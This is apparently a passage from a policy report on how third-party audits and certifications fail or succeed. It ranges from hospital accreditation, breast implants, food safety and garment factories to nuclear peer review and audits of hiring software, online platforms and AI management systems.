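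CMS has also tested sending observers with the accreditor's surveyors. This removes the delay between the two visits, but surveyors will probably be more careful while an official is watching. The suspended re-checks were a better test of ordinary surveys, and without them CMS has much less evidence on what accreditors miss.

Supervisors also have to deal with accreditors that sell advice to the hospitals they survey. An accreditor knows its own standard well, and a hospital may learn a lot from a practice survey. But if surveyors find a serious fault soon afterwards, they are also criticising their colleagues' work, and a hospital might think that buying the advice will help it pass. Separating the advisers from the surveyors helps more with the first problem than the second, because the same organisation still earns both fees.

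In February 2024 CMS proposed restricting accreditors from selling consulting to the hospitals they accredit, including in the 12 months before a scheduled survey. Its June 2026 rule on accreditors, rather than the proposal, is the source for the limits that now apply. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act offers a simpler model by barring auditors from selling many such services to the companies they audit.

### PIP breast implants

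Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. It filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone described in its application. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures.

The EU leaves most approval of medical devices to "notified bodies", which are certifiers authorised by national governments. Manufacturers choose and pay them. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, which visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), PIP knew about every visit in advance, and the certifier never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that the delivery notes and invoices would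 have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

The second of the five conditions therefore failed, because the auditor did not see whether the company met the standard. The standard covered the hazard, since it required PIP to make the implants as it had described. The failure does not imply that the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, knew of the fraud and kept quiet. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it, and PIP's founder went to prison for fraud.

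The court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once there was evidence that a device might not comply. A supervisor that read TÜV Rheinland's files might therefore have found that the company had done everything the law clearly required. A repeat inspection that tested a few implants would have been much more likely to expose the fraud.

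National courts disagreed about who should pay. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, but ruled in another case in 2020 that patients could in principle claim damages from a notified body. In France, one appeal court cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, and another found it negligent in 2021.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, addressed the main weakness by introducing surprise audits at least once every five years and requiring notified bodies to test product samples. It also brought in experts from the European Commission and other countries to help assess notified bodies, so that a government is not the only judge of the certifiers it has authorised. One surprise visit in five years is a weak deterrent by itself. Testing implants already on sale is more promising, because a company can't alter them the way it can tidy a factory before a visit.

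### Jensen Farms melons

In 2011, melons from Jensen Farms in Colorado caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection that is especially dangerous for older people. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 147 illnesses and 33 deaths. On 25 July, about a week before the first known illness, a private auditor had given the farm's packing house 96 points out of 100 and rated it "superior". The auditor worked for a subcontractor of PrimusLabs, a food safety company.

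The farm had recently replaced its cooling and washing equipment with a second-hand machine designed for potatoes, and it washed the melons without any disinfectant. The auditor noted the missing disinfectant on the form. But according to a 2012 report by House Energy and Commerce Committee staff, the audit did not require farms to follow the Food and Drug Administration's guidance, which recommended more protection. After the outbreak, government inspectors also found pools of water on the floor and equipment that was hard to clean.

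The main failure here was in the first condition, because the standard allowed a farm to pass with a serious hazard that the auditor could see. The third condition also failed in part, because a buyer who looked only at the score would not have learned what the auditor had written. The second may have failed too, if the auditor overlooked the water and the dirty equipment.

A second auditor with the same checklist might well have given the same high score, so repeat inspections could have made the audit look reliable. Someone needed to compare the checklist with what scientists knew about listeria. The scoring also needed a rule that a farm fails for certain faults, such as untreated wash water, whatever its total score. Without that rule, a farm can make up for a deadly hazard with good marks on other items, such as toilets and paperwork.

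## What follows a failed audit

Even if an auditor finds a locked fire exit and reports it honestly, the exit will stay locked unless someone has a reason to open it. Sometimes the report is reason enough, because the managers did not know. Otherwise, the company has to face consequences for leaving it locked. A regulator can withdraw a licence, a buyer can stop ordering, an insurer can charge more and a court can award damages. Other companies can put pressure on a chief executive whose plant endangers the industry's reputation. Publishing the report lets customers, employees and journalists apply pressure too.

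These threats work only if the company expects ignoring them to cost more than the repair. Suppose a fire escape costs $100,000, and a factory earns $400,000 from a customer that threatens to leave unless it is built. The factory expects to save money by doing nothing if it thinks the chance of losing the customer is below 25 percent. It will probably base that estimate more on what happened to other suppliers that failed an audit than on the wording of the contract.

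### Gap's suppliers, with and without a threat

When suppliers failed its labour audits, the clothing company Gap mostly cooperated with them under one approach and threatened to reduce their orders under another. *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2025) estimates the effect of each approach with a regression discontinuity design, which here compares factories that barely failed an audit with factories that barely passed. The two groups should be much alike, so a later difference between them is probably due to the grade.

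A failing grade made suppliers 22 percentage points more likely to pass their next audit, but only where Gap threatened a penalty. An earlier draft, *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (2020), describes data from more than 1,000 factories between 2010 and 2019. According to the Rotman School of Management, where Distelhorst teaches, suppliers in highly competitive markets and long-standing Gap suppliers improved most. Both groups probably had more to lose, since Gap could easily replace suppliers in competitive markets and its long-standing suppliers depended on its orders. However, the study measures improvement by another audit result, and a threat also gives a factory more reason to hide its faults.

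*Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) found that suppliers were more likely to improve when buyers took a cooperative approach to monitoring, especially if the auditors were highly trained. It also found more improvement where suppliers faced outside pressure in their own country. The finding on cooperation seems to conflict with the Gap study, but the two are compatible if a threat gives managers a reason to fix a fault and a helpful auditor shows them how. The Gap study is the better evidence on threats, because buyers that choose to cooperate may also choose better suppliers.

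### More inspections, same penalties

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), by the researchers who ran the Gujarat audit experiment, tests what happens when a regulator inspects plants more often but punishes as before. A randomly chosen group of plants received about twice as many government inspections as a control group. Pollution fell only slightly. Some plants that would have been just over the legal limit moved to just under it, and the rest changed little.

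Most of the plants already had equipment that could have cut their pollution sharply, but they had little reason to run it because the regulator usually punished only extreme violations. The extra inspections found many more plants at one or two times the limit but no additional ones at five or ten times, because inspectors were already visiting the worst polluters. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* (Microeconomic Insights) compares this to impounding the cars of one in a hundred speeding drivers, a threat that someone driving slightly too fast can ignore.

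Duflo and colleagues estimate from a model that inspections cut pollution three times as much when the regulator chooses the plants as when a lottery does, so the trial does not show that inspections are useless. Half of the plants normally got fewer than one inspection a year, while those that the regulator expected to be dirtiest could get ten. Duflo and colleagues recommend milder penalties that a plant can expect every time, such as a charge for each unit of pollution. A regulator may be more willing to impose such a charge than to close a factory that employs 500 people.

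### Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza

Before 2013, clothing brands relied mainly on voluntary "social audits" of their suppliers' working conditions. Government inspection in Bangladesh was weak. Inspectors announced their visits and had up to three years to return to a factory where they had found violations, according to *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020).

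In August 2012 the Italian certifier RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, for decent and safe working conditions, after an audit by a local subcontractor. Weeks later a fire there killed about 260 people. One worker told the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on the days auditors came. RINA has defended its work, according to Just Style's *Auditing firm RINA defends actions over fatal Ali Enterprises fire* (2018).

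In April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed 1,134 people. TÜV Rheinland, the certifier in the breast implant case, had audited one of the factories. The building's owner had illegally converted it from commercial to industrial use, and an audit of working hours and fire extinguishers could easily miss that.

Neither factory's buyers had a report that the building was dangerous, so nobody had to decide how to act on one. But the lack of consequences for auditors may help explain why the audits were so poor. ECCHR's *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan*, a report by a legal group that works with the victims' families, argues that certificates "generate a high level of trust while incurring almost no legal risk".

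KiK, a German retailer and the factory's main customer, paid the families compensation after an international campaign, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The auditor, RINA, paid them nothing. It took part in months of mediation but refused to sign an agreement that would have compensated the families and required it to improve its audits, as the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* describes.

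Making auditors liable would give them a reason to test the exits, but they would also have to charge more or refuse the dangerous factories that most need checking. If a factory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster for which the auditor would owe $10 million, the expected cost is $1,000, which could exceed the whole fee. A small local subcontractor could not pay $10 million, so liability would have to reach the company whose name is on the certificate. Limiting liability to negligence would reduce the burden on careful auditors, but courts can take a decade to decide what counts as negligent, as they did in the breast implant cases.

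### The Bangladesh Accord

After Rana Plaza, mostly European brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with trade unions. A group of mostly American brands set up a similar but less binding programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The Accord changed several things at once:

| | Earlier social audits | Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Brands' commitment | Voluntary | Legally binding agreement with unions |
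| Who inspects | Commercial social auditors | Independent engineers |
| What they inspect | Working conditions in general | Fire, electrical and structural safety |
| Who sees the findings | Usually the factory and its buyers | Anyone |
| If the factory refuses to make repairs | Each buyer decides | All the brands in the Accord stop ordering |

The last change makes the threat much larger. A factory with twenty equal customers loses 5 percent of its orders if one leaves, but may lose nearly all of them if the customers leave together. The agreement that succeeded the Accord included 248 brands and retailers in September 2026, according to the organisation that runs it (International Accord, 2026). Anyone can look up a factory's inspection reports and repair plan on the organisation's website.

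Since 2020 the RMG Sustainability Council, a body run jointly by brands, unions and factory owners, has carried out the inspections. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) covers 1,773 factories and gives these figures for 30 June 2026:

| Type of hazard | Hazards found | Inspectors have confirmed the repair | Confirmed, or ready for inspectors to check |
|---|---|---|---|
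| All fire, electrical and structural | 156,325 | 81% | 88% |
| Blocked or unsafe escape routes | 25,559 | 75% | 89% |
| Fire alarms and detectors | 3,324 | 55% | 66% |
| Sprinklers and other fire suppression | 2,896 | 52% | 63% |
| Strengthening of the structure | 12,428 | 74% | 79% |

More than 125,000 confirmed repairs are a far better result than any the earlier audits are known to have achieved. But the average completion rate counts a loose cable the same as a missing sprinkler system, and electrical repairs, which are 92 percent complete, raise it considerably. Some of the unfinished repairs may be for hazards found recently, since inspectors found 60,413 of the hazards on return visits.

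Factories can make repairs much faster when delay is expensive, as the council's separate count of boilers shows. Inspectors found critical faults in 641 boilers. Factories had repaired 51 percent of these, temporarily shut down 36 percent and permanently shut down 13 percent, so none was still running with a known critical fault. Delay is less expensive for a factory without sprinklers, because it can keep producing while it waits.

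The threat of losing orders is also less credible when most suppliers are late. About 1,000 of some 1,700 factories were behind schedule when the council took over, according to The Daily Star's *10 years after Rana Plaza disaster*. Brands could hardly have dropped all of them. The newspaper gives a repair rate of 91 percent for January 2023. The council has since changed its method, so the lower figure for 2026 doesn't show that factories have become more dangerous.

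### Did the Accord save lives?

No study has measured how many deaths the Accord prevented. Collapses like Rana Plaza are so rare that even a decade without one would be weak evidence that it worked. The best argument that the Accord saved lives is that its repairs directly reduce the danger. A strengthened column makes a collapse less likely whether or not anyone follows the safety manual. The same argument for most management standards requires many more steps.

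Bossavie and colleagues estimated the combined effect of everything that changed after Rana Plaza, including the Accord, the Alliance and a higher minimum wage. They compared garment workers with workers in a weighted mix of other industries that had followed similar trends before 2013. An index of working conditions, which includes health, safety and benefits other than pay, improved by 0.45 standard deviations. But by 2016 women's wages were 20 to 25 percent lower than expected from the comparison group. Factories had paid for most of the repairs while buyers pressed them for lower prices, and the factories may have recovered some of the cost from their workers. The study can't show how much of either change was due to the Accord.

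Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* reports a randomised trial of one part of the Alliance's programme. The 29 participating brands enforced a legal requirement for joint safety committees of workers and managers at half of 84 factories. A safety index based mainly on physical checks improved by 0.16 standard deviations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after another four or five months. The share of workers who visited the factory clinic fell by about 15 percent.

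Only the better-managed factories improved. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on penalties, because the worst factories may not know how to comply. If they lose their orders, their workers may move to factories that nobody inspects. In 2017 the Accord and the Alliance together covered only about 63 percent of workers in Bangladesh's export clothing factories (NYU Stern, 2017).

Labour groups also object that factory owners now help to run the council that inspects their factories. The Clean Clothes Campaign and two other groups warned that conditions could "backslide into disaster", according to *Bangladesh labour groups warn factory safety risks backsliding into disaster*. The International Accord says a plan to let workers complain about a wider range of problems has been on hold since February 2026. The delay is concerning, but the repair figures don't yet show a decline.

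### One press release and 210 inspections

The Accord combined publicity with the loss of orders, so we can't tell from its record what publicity does alone. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, provides a better test. In 2009 it began issuing a press release whenever a fine exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared what happened after fines just above and just below the cutoff. Both groups of workplaces had been inspected and fined, so the main difference was the publicity.

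Johnson's *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that after OSHA issued a press release about a workplace's violations, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at similar workplaces within about three miles. An ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48 percent. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. Injuries at other workplaces also fell, so employers had improved more than their paperwork.

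The improvement occurred only in areas with strong unions. Employers seem to have feared how their workers would respond to the news, for example by demanding changes together. Publishing an audit may therefore achieve little if the people who read it have no power over the company. OSHA also named only serious offenders, and one large fine is easier for a journalist to write about than a database of 1,700 factories.

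### Peer reviews of American nuclear plants

The American nuclear industry does nearly the opposite by keeping its grades secret. In 1979, after part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO in detail while considering whether oil companies should copy it. At the time, 26 utilities owned the 66 nuclear sites.

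Every two years INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each site for two weeks. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. They watch staff at work and in simulators, and avoid checklists. INPO then grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. Around 40 percent of sites received a 1, another 40 to 50 percent a 2, and the remaining 10 to 15 percent a 3 or 4.

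Once a year, INPO's president privately reads out every site's grade to the assembled chief executives, and any executive whose plant received a 4 has to explain it on the spot. The executives have good reason to care about each other's plants, because one accident could turn the public against all of them. Clothing manufacturers have less reason to care about their rivals' safety, since they might gain orders when a rival's factory burns down.

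Sites with good grades also pay less for insurance. The utilities jointly own the insurer, which covers damage to their plants and expects its customers to belong to INPO, so a utility that left INPO would probably lose its cover. The policy covers only the utility's own property, but a meltdown would also harm its neighbours, so the insurer's interests are close to the public's.

The history of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that INPO's success depended partly on federal authority, although Claims Journal reported in 2010 that it did not depend on such authority, penalties or public embarrassment. INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the plant from December 1984, including employees asleep at work, and kept pressing the owner. Several executives lost their jobs in 1988, after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had ordered the plant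 to shut down. INPO's criticism contributed to the shutdown and the departures, but more than three years of pressure from peers had not been enough without the NRC's order.

Chemical executives in the Responsible Care program also pressed lagging companies at industry meetings, apparently without reducing pollution. But the program had nothing like INPO's detailed inspections or its link to insurance.

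### Did INPO make nuclear plants safer?

American nuclear plants became much safer by several measures. Automatic emergency shutdowns became far less common, and the commission reports that the rate of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. It concludes that INPO "does appear to have helped".

That is plausible but hard to prove, because every utility joined and there was no comparison group. Federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience and improved their equipment. The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it seems. About 100 reactors ran for 30 years, or 3,000 reactor-years. Even if each reactor had a 1 in 3,000 chance of a meltdown each year, there would still be a 37 percent chance of no meltdowns.

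INPO's secrecy makes its effect even harder to measure. If researchers had the grades, they could compare sites just on either side of the line between a 2 and a 3, much as Amengual and Distelhorst did for Gap. Without them, outsiders also can't tell whether the high share of good grades reflects safe plants or lenient colleagues. INPO hasn't given any site a 5, which would trigger a shutdown, since the late 1980s. It could be that no plant has been bad enough, or that inspectors avoid a grade with such drastic consequences. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an organisation funded by the industry can be impartial.

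### Publication or candour

The main argument for secrecy is that people disclose less when doing so can harm them. Boudreau cites research by Morantz and Mas (2008), who found that workers report fewer injuries when they are more likely to be punished for reporting them. An engineer may likewise keep quiet about a mistake if they expect it to appear in the newspaper. INPO avoids this by removing the site's name before it shares a lesson with other plants.

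When audit results are secret, neighbours of a badly run plant don't know to complain, and outsiders can't check whether the inspectors are too lenient. Secrecy is safest where someone with the power to act still sees the worst results, as when INPO tells the NRC about serious problems at a plant. Garment workers in countries with weak inspectors have no such protection, so the case for publishing results is much stronger there.

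No study reviewed here compares publishing audit findings with keeping them confidential in the same industry, but an audit scheme can publish some findings and withhold others. An auditor can see that a building lacks sprinklers without being told, so auditors would still find most problems of this kind if the results were published. Near misses and doubts about a design often come to light only because an employee mentions them, so these are better kept confidential unless they reveal an immediate danger.

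Another compromise is to publish only the problems the company fails to fix by a deadline, as the PCAOB does with audit firms' quality control. The deadline should depend on the danger. A year may be reasonable for poor training records, but workers need to know about a locked fire exit immediately.

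## Audits already required of software and online companies

New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, the European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered privacy assessments of companies such as Facebook. Many other companies buy privacy seals or security certificates to win customers. The outside auditors in these schemes examine software, data and company statements, much as an AI auditor would. But there is less evidence on these schemes than on audits of hospitals and factories, and most of it is about whether companies followed a rule, not whether anyone was safer as a result.

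### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The law took effect in July 2023.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each race and sex. This is the share of the group that the tool selects, divided by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 40 percent of male applicants and 30 percent of female ones, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The city's rules also leave many decisions to the auditor, including how to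 get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024).

Few employers published an audit. Groves and colleagues (2024), cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), found 19 in the law's first six months, in a city of more than eight million people. Wright and colleagues (2024) titled their study of the law *Null Compliance*. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website doesn't use such a tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or is breaking the law.

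Employers had wide discretion to decide that New York City's AI audit law did not cover them. Under rules the city issued in April 2023, an employer needs an audit if the tool's output outweighs the other factors in a decision. Several clients of one adviser then dropped their plans for an audit because they thought their staff were involved enough in the decisions, according to ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*. A recruiter might read only the top 50 of 1,000 applications ranked by a tool. The employer could argue that a person made every hiring decision, even though the tool effectively rejected the other 950 applicants.

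This discretion probably also makes the published audits unrepresentative. An employer that expects a bad ratio has the most to gain from deciding that the law does not apply, because publishing the ratio could help a rejected candidate sue. So we can't use the published ratios to judge how biased hiring tools are in general.

The fines were large enough to matter. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts them at up to $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 for a violation that lasts a year. If an audit cost $20,000, an employer would save money on average by getting one if the chance of paying the full fine was above 4 percent.

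But employers had little reason to expect even that. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city received only two complaints in two years. Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they don't know to complain. 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reports that the city also had trouble spotting violations by employers that disclosed nothing.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's staff re-examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the city had found one. If all 17 were real, the city had missed 94 percent of them, a worse record than that of the hospital accreditors whose work Medicare re-checked.

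The city agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it now has more money and staff. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the FTC and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

Stricter enforcement will help with employers that clearly use a covered tool and publish nothing, but less with those that have a defensible argument for exemption. The city could require every large employer to state publicly whether it uses software to screen applicants and, if it claims an exemption, to explain why. Inspectors would then have a statement to check, and applicants would know whether to complain.

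### Large platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of online platforms and search engines designated by the European Commission. The Commission designates any with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. *Explaining VLOP* (Rijo, 2026) describes this as a test of size, not a finding of wrongdoing. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), so the audit requirement now covers an AI chatbot.

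Designated services must assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children. An independent auditor must check their compliance every year. Each service chooses and pays its own auditor (Zornetta 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*). However, the law forbids conflicts of interest, limits how long an auditor can keep the same client, and gives auditors access to data and premises. Three of the Big Four accounting firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) carried out 17 of the first 19 audits.

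KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds:

| | Reports published in 2024 | Reports published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services in the comparison | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Opinions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Opinions on single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

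Compact's *From regulation to reality* gives a higher figure for the first round, with 18 of the 19 overall opinions negative. It counts both adverse opinions (the service does not comply) and qualified ones (the service complies, with some exceptions) as negative. The two figures probably differ because KPMG lists two services separately as having no overall opinion.

A service can comply with nearly all of its obligations and still get a negative overall opinion. If a service had 50 obligations and a 6 percent chance of failing each, independently of the others, it would have a 95 percent chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.94⁵⁰). The opinions on single obligations are more useful. In 2025 platforms most often failed the obligation to tell users promptly what they had decided about content the users reported and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave negative opinions on this obligation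 in 43 percent of the reports.

The fall in negative opinions from 11 to 6 percent may reflect real improvement, since companies had a year to fix what the first auditors found. But the second round includes four services that were not in the first. The three shares also add up to 100 percent, so they seem to leave out obligations on which the auditor gave no opinion. If auditors failed a company on 11 of 100 obligations one year and declined to judge 5 of those 11 the next, the share of negative opinions would fall from 11 to 6 percent (6 of 95) even if the company had changed nothing. Auditors withheld opinions in both rounds, so this can't explain the whole fall, but something similar did happen at one company.

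### X changes its auditor

FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter), was the only auditor in the first round to conclude that a platform had failed in its duties to assess and reduce risks, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommendations, content moderation and advertising affected those risks. X said it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but did not provide it.

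X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission was already investigating it and might disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no opinion on any duty that the Commission was investigating. In KPMG's analysis of the second round of audits, X has no negative opinions on individual obligations.

BDO was following guidance from an industry group to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. The group's stated reason is that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. That justifies caution, but an auditor could state what evidence it had. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, four other services received no opinion on their risk duties for the same reason. The practice removes the audit where the regulator already suspects a problem, and investigations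 can last for years.

We can't be sure why X changed auditors. AliExpress changed too, and some EU rules for other kinds of audit require companies to change auditors periodically. But the sequence is what we would expect from auditor shopping, and the law did not prevent it. A reform like Gujarat's would have prevented it, because the plants there could not choose their auditors.

Auditors also treated similar situations differently. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations, while the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason. A reader who compared only these results would conclude that X had done worse.

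In December 2025, after X had replaced its auditor, the European Commission fined the company €120 million for breaking the transparency rules of the Digital Services Act. The Commission's investigation into X's risk duties was still open. By January 2026 the Commission had opened 15 investigations under the Act and concluded three, one with a fine and two with binding commitments from the company investigated.

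### Checking documents or testing the software

The first auditors mostly checked whether platforms had the right documents and procedures. According to Albert, they looked for a formal risk assessment and a stated response to each risk, but rarely judged whether the responses were adequate. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It examined how auditors checked rules on advertising to children, advertising based on sensitive data and explaining recommendations, and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth.

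The auditors used a general standard for audits of matters other than company accounts. It calls for inspecting records, watching procedures, interviewing staff, asking third parties for confirmation and repeating some of the company's own checks. These methods work well for an accounting control that operates the same way every day, whereas recommendation software responds differently to every user and changes often.

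Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok that shows what such an audit can miss. TikTok tells users why it has recommended a video. Researchers set up accounts that had never posted a comment, yet for 34 percent of the videos shown to these accounts, TikTok's explanation was that the user had commented on similar videos. An auditor who only read TikTok's description of the feature could have confirmed that every video came with an explanation, but would have had to use the app to find out that many explanations were false.

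Solarova and colleagues therefore recommend testing platforms with simulated users. For example, an auditor could create accounts that differ only in the user's stated age and compare the advertisements each one receives. Auditors would still need to check documents, because simulated users can't show who inside the company knew about a problem or what data the company keeps. The result can depend on details such as session length, so the auditor has to publish the method.

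Vague rules make consistent audits harder. All eight platforms in DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* passed the requirement to let influencers label paid posts, although their auditors interpreted it differently. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises auditors for being reluctant to interpret the law at all. Zornetta points out that financial auditors have standards developed over decades, whereas platforms still report in different formats and use different measures.

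More specific guidance seems to have helped. The Commission published guidelines on protecting children in July 2025, and most companies now compare their practices with them, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). That gives auditors something definite to check, though a company may say it follows the guidelines without doing so.

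Even a clear audit finding doesn't guarantee that the company will change. In the 2026 round, Pornhub again refused to verify the age of every visitor, arguing that it would create privacy risks and push people to less safe sites. FTI, its auditor, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row. It was then up to the Commission to decide whether Pornhub's argument was good enough and, if not, to act.

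These results don't show whether the audits have reduced harm. Scott and Jahangir note that the reports measure companies against the law's requirements and don't address whether users are safe.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011 Facebook settled an FTC case about its privacy practices and agreed to have an outside firm assess them every two years. PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) assessed the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of the assessment through a freedom of information request.

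Yet during that period, Facebook discovered one of the largest misuses of its users' data. An app had collected information on millions of people in 2014, when Facebook's rules still allowed this. In late 2015, Facebook learned that the app's developer had broken its rules by selling the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018). EPIC puts the number of people affected at 87 million.

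It was unclear in 2018 whether Facebook had told PwC about the outsider's sale of data, according to Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook*. If it had not, the second of the five conditions failed, because the auditor did not see the problem. If PwC knew and left the sale out of its report, the third failed. The first may also have failed, since an assessor asked only whether a company's controls are working may not think such a sale belongs in the report.

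The favourable report was also useful to Facebook. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a House hearing in 2018 that the audits had "not found material issues" with its privacy programmes, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*. Marc Rotenberg of EPIC called the affair an "absolute failure" of oversight and also blamed the FTC for not acting sooner.

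We can't tell from one scandal how often such assessments fail, because nobody hears about the breaches they prevent. But the scandal suggests an inexpensive safeguard. The regulator could require the company to give its assessor a signed list of every serious incident it knows about, and penalize omissions. The assessor would then have to explain in the report how the controls could be effective despite those incidents.

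### Website trust seals

In the 2000s many websites displayed seals from private certifiers to reassure visitors. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, by Benjamin Edelman of Harvard Business School, compared sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, with ratings from SiteAdvisor, an automated service that tested websites for safety. In a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, Edelman found that 5.4 percent of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the rest.

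This is adverse selection. An honest, well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, whereas a dubious site gains a lot. Suppose 250 of 10,000 sites are untrustworthy, and that 22 percent of these get a seal but only 10 percent of the honest ones do. Then 55 of the 1,030 sites with seals are untrustworthy (5.3 percent), compared with 195 of the 8,970 without (2.2 percent). A visitor who trusts the seal will therefore be misled more often, even though the seal has not made any site worse.

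A strict certifier could prevent this by turning dubious sites away. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2006) points out that certifiers have little reason to do so when they earn a fee for each certificate and nothing for a refusal. The outcome isn't inevitable, since Edelman found that sites certified by BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, did not show the same pattern.

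TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's findings. It said that on average 12 percent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. Both statements could be true without contradicting Edelman. The changes may have improved the sites that applied but still left them worse than sites that did not apply, and the refusal rate doesn't show whether TRUSTe refused the right applicants.

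A better reply would be that the seal and the ratings measured different things. TRUSTe assessed how a site handled personal information, and a site could describe its data practices honestly while offering harmful downloads. Visitors who saw the word "trust" probably did not make that distinction. Edelman was also on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which the study disclosed. The difference between certified and uncertified sites remained after the study adjusted for their popularity and, roughly, for their type.

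### Security certificates and the Delve allegations

Companies that buy software often ask the supplier for a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's controls for protecting data. A Type I report covers how the controls are designed on a particular date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate states that the supplier has a management system for information security, under which it identifies risks, assigns responsibility for them and reviews its own performance.

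ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. A certified company must have a process for assessing and managing the risks of its AI systems. The certificate does not show that any particular model is safe, just as an ISO 14001 certificate does not show that a factory's emissions are low. An auditor could correctly certify a developer whose newest model helps people carry out cyberattacks, if the developer had followed a suitable process for assessing that risk.

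Measuring whether these certificates prevent security breaches would be hard, because companies with valuable data are more likely both to need a certificate and to attract hackers.

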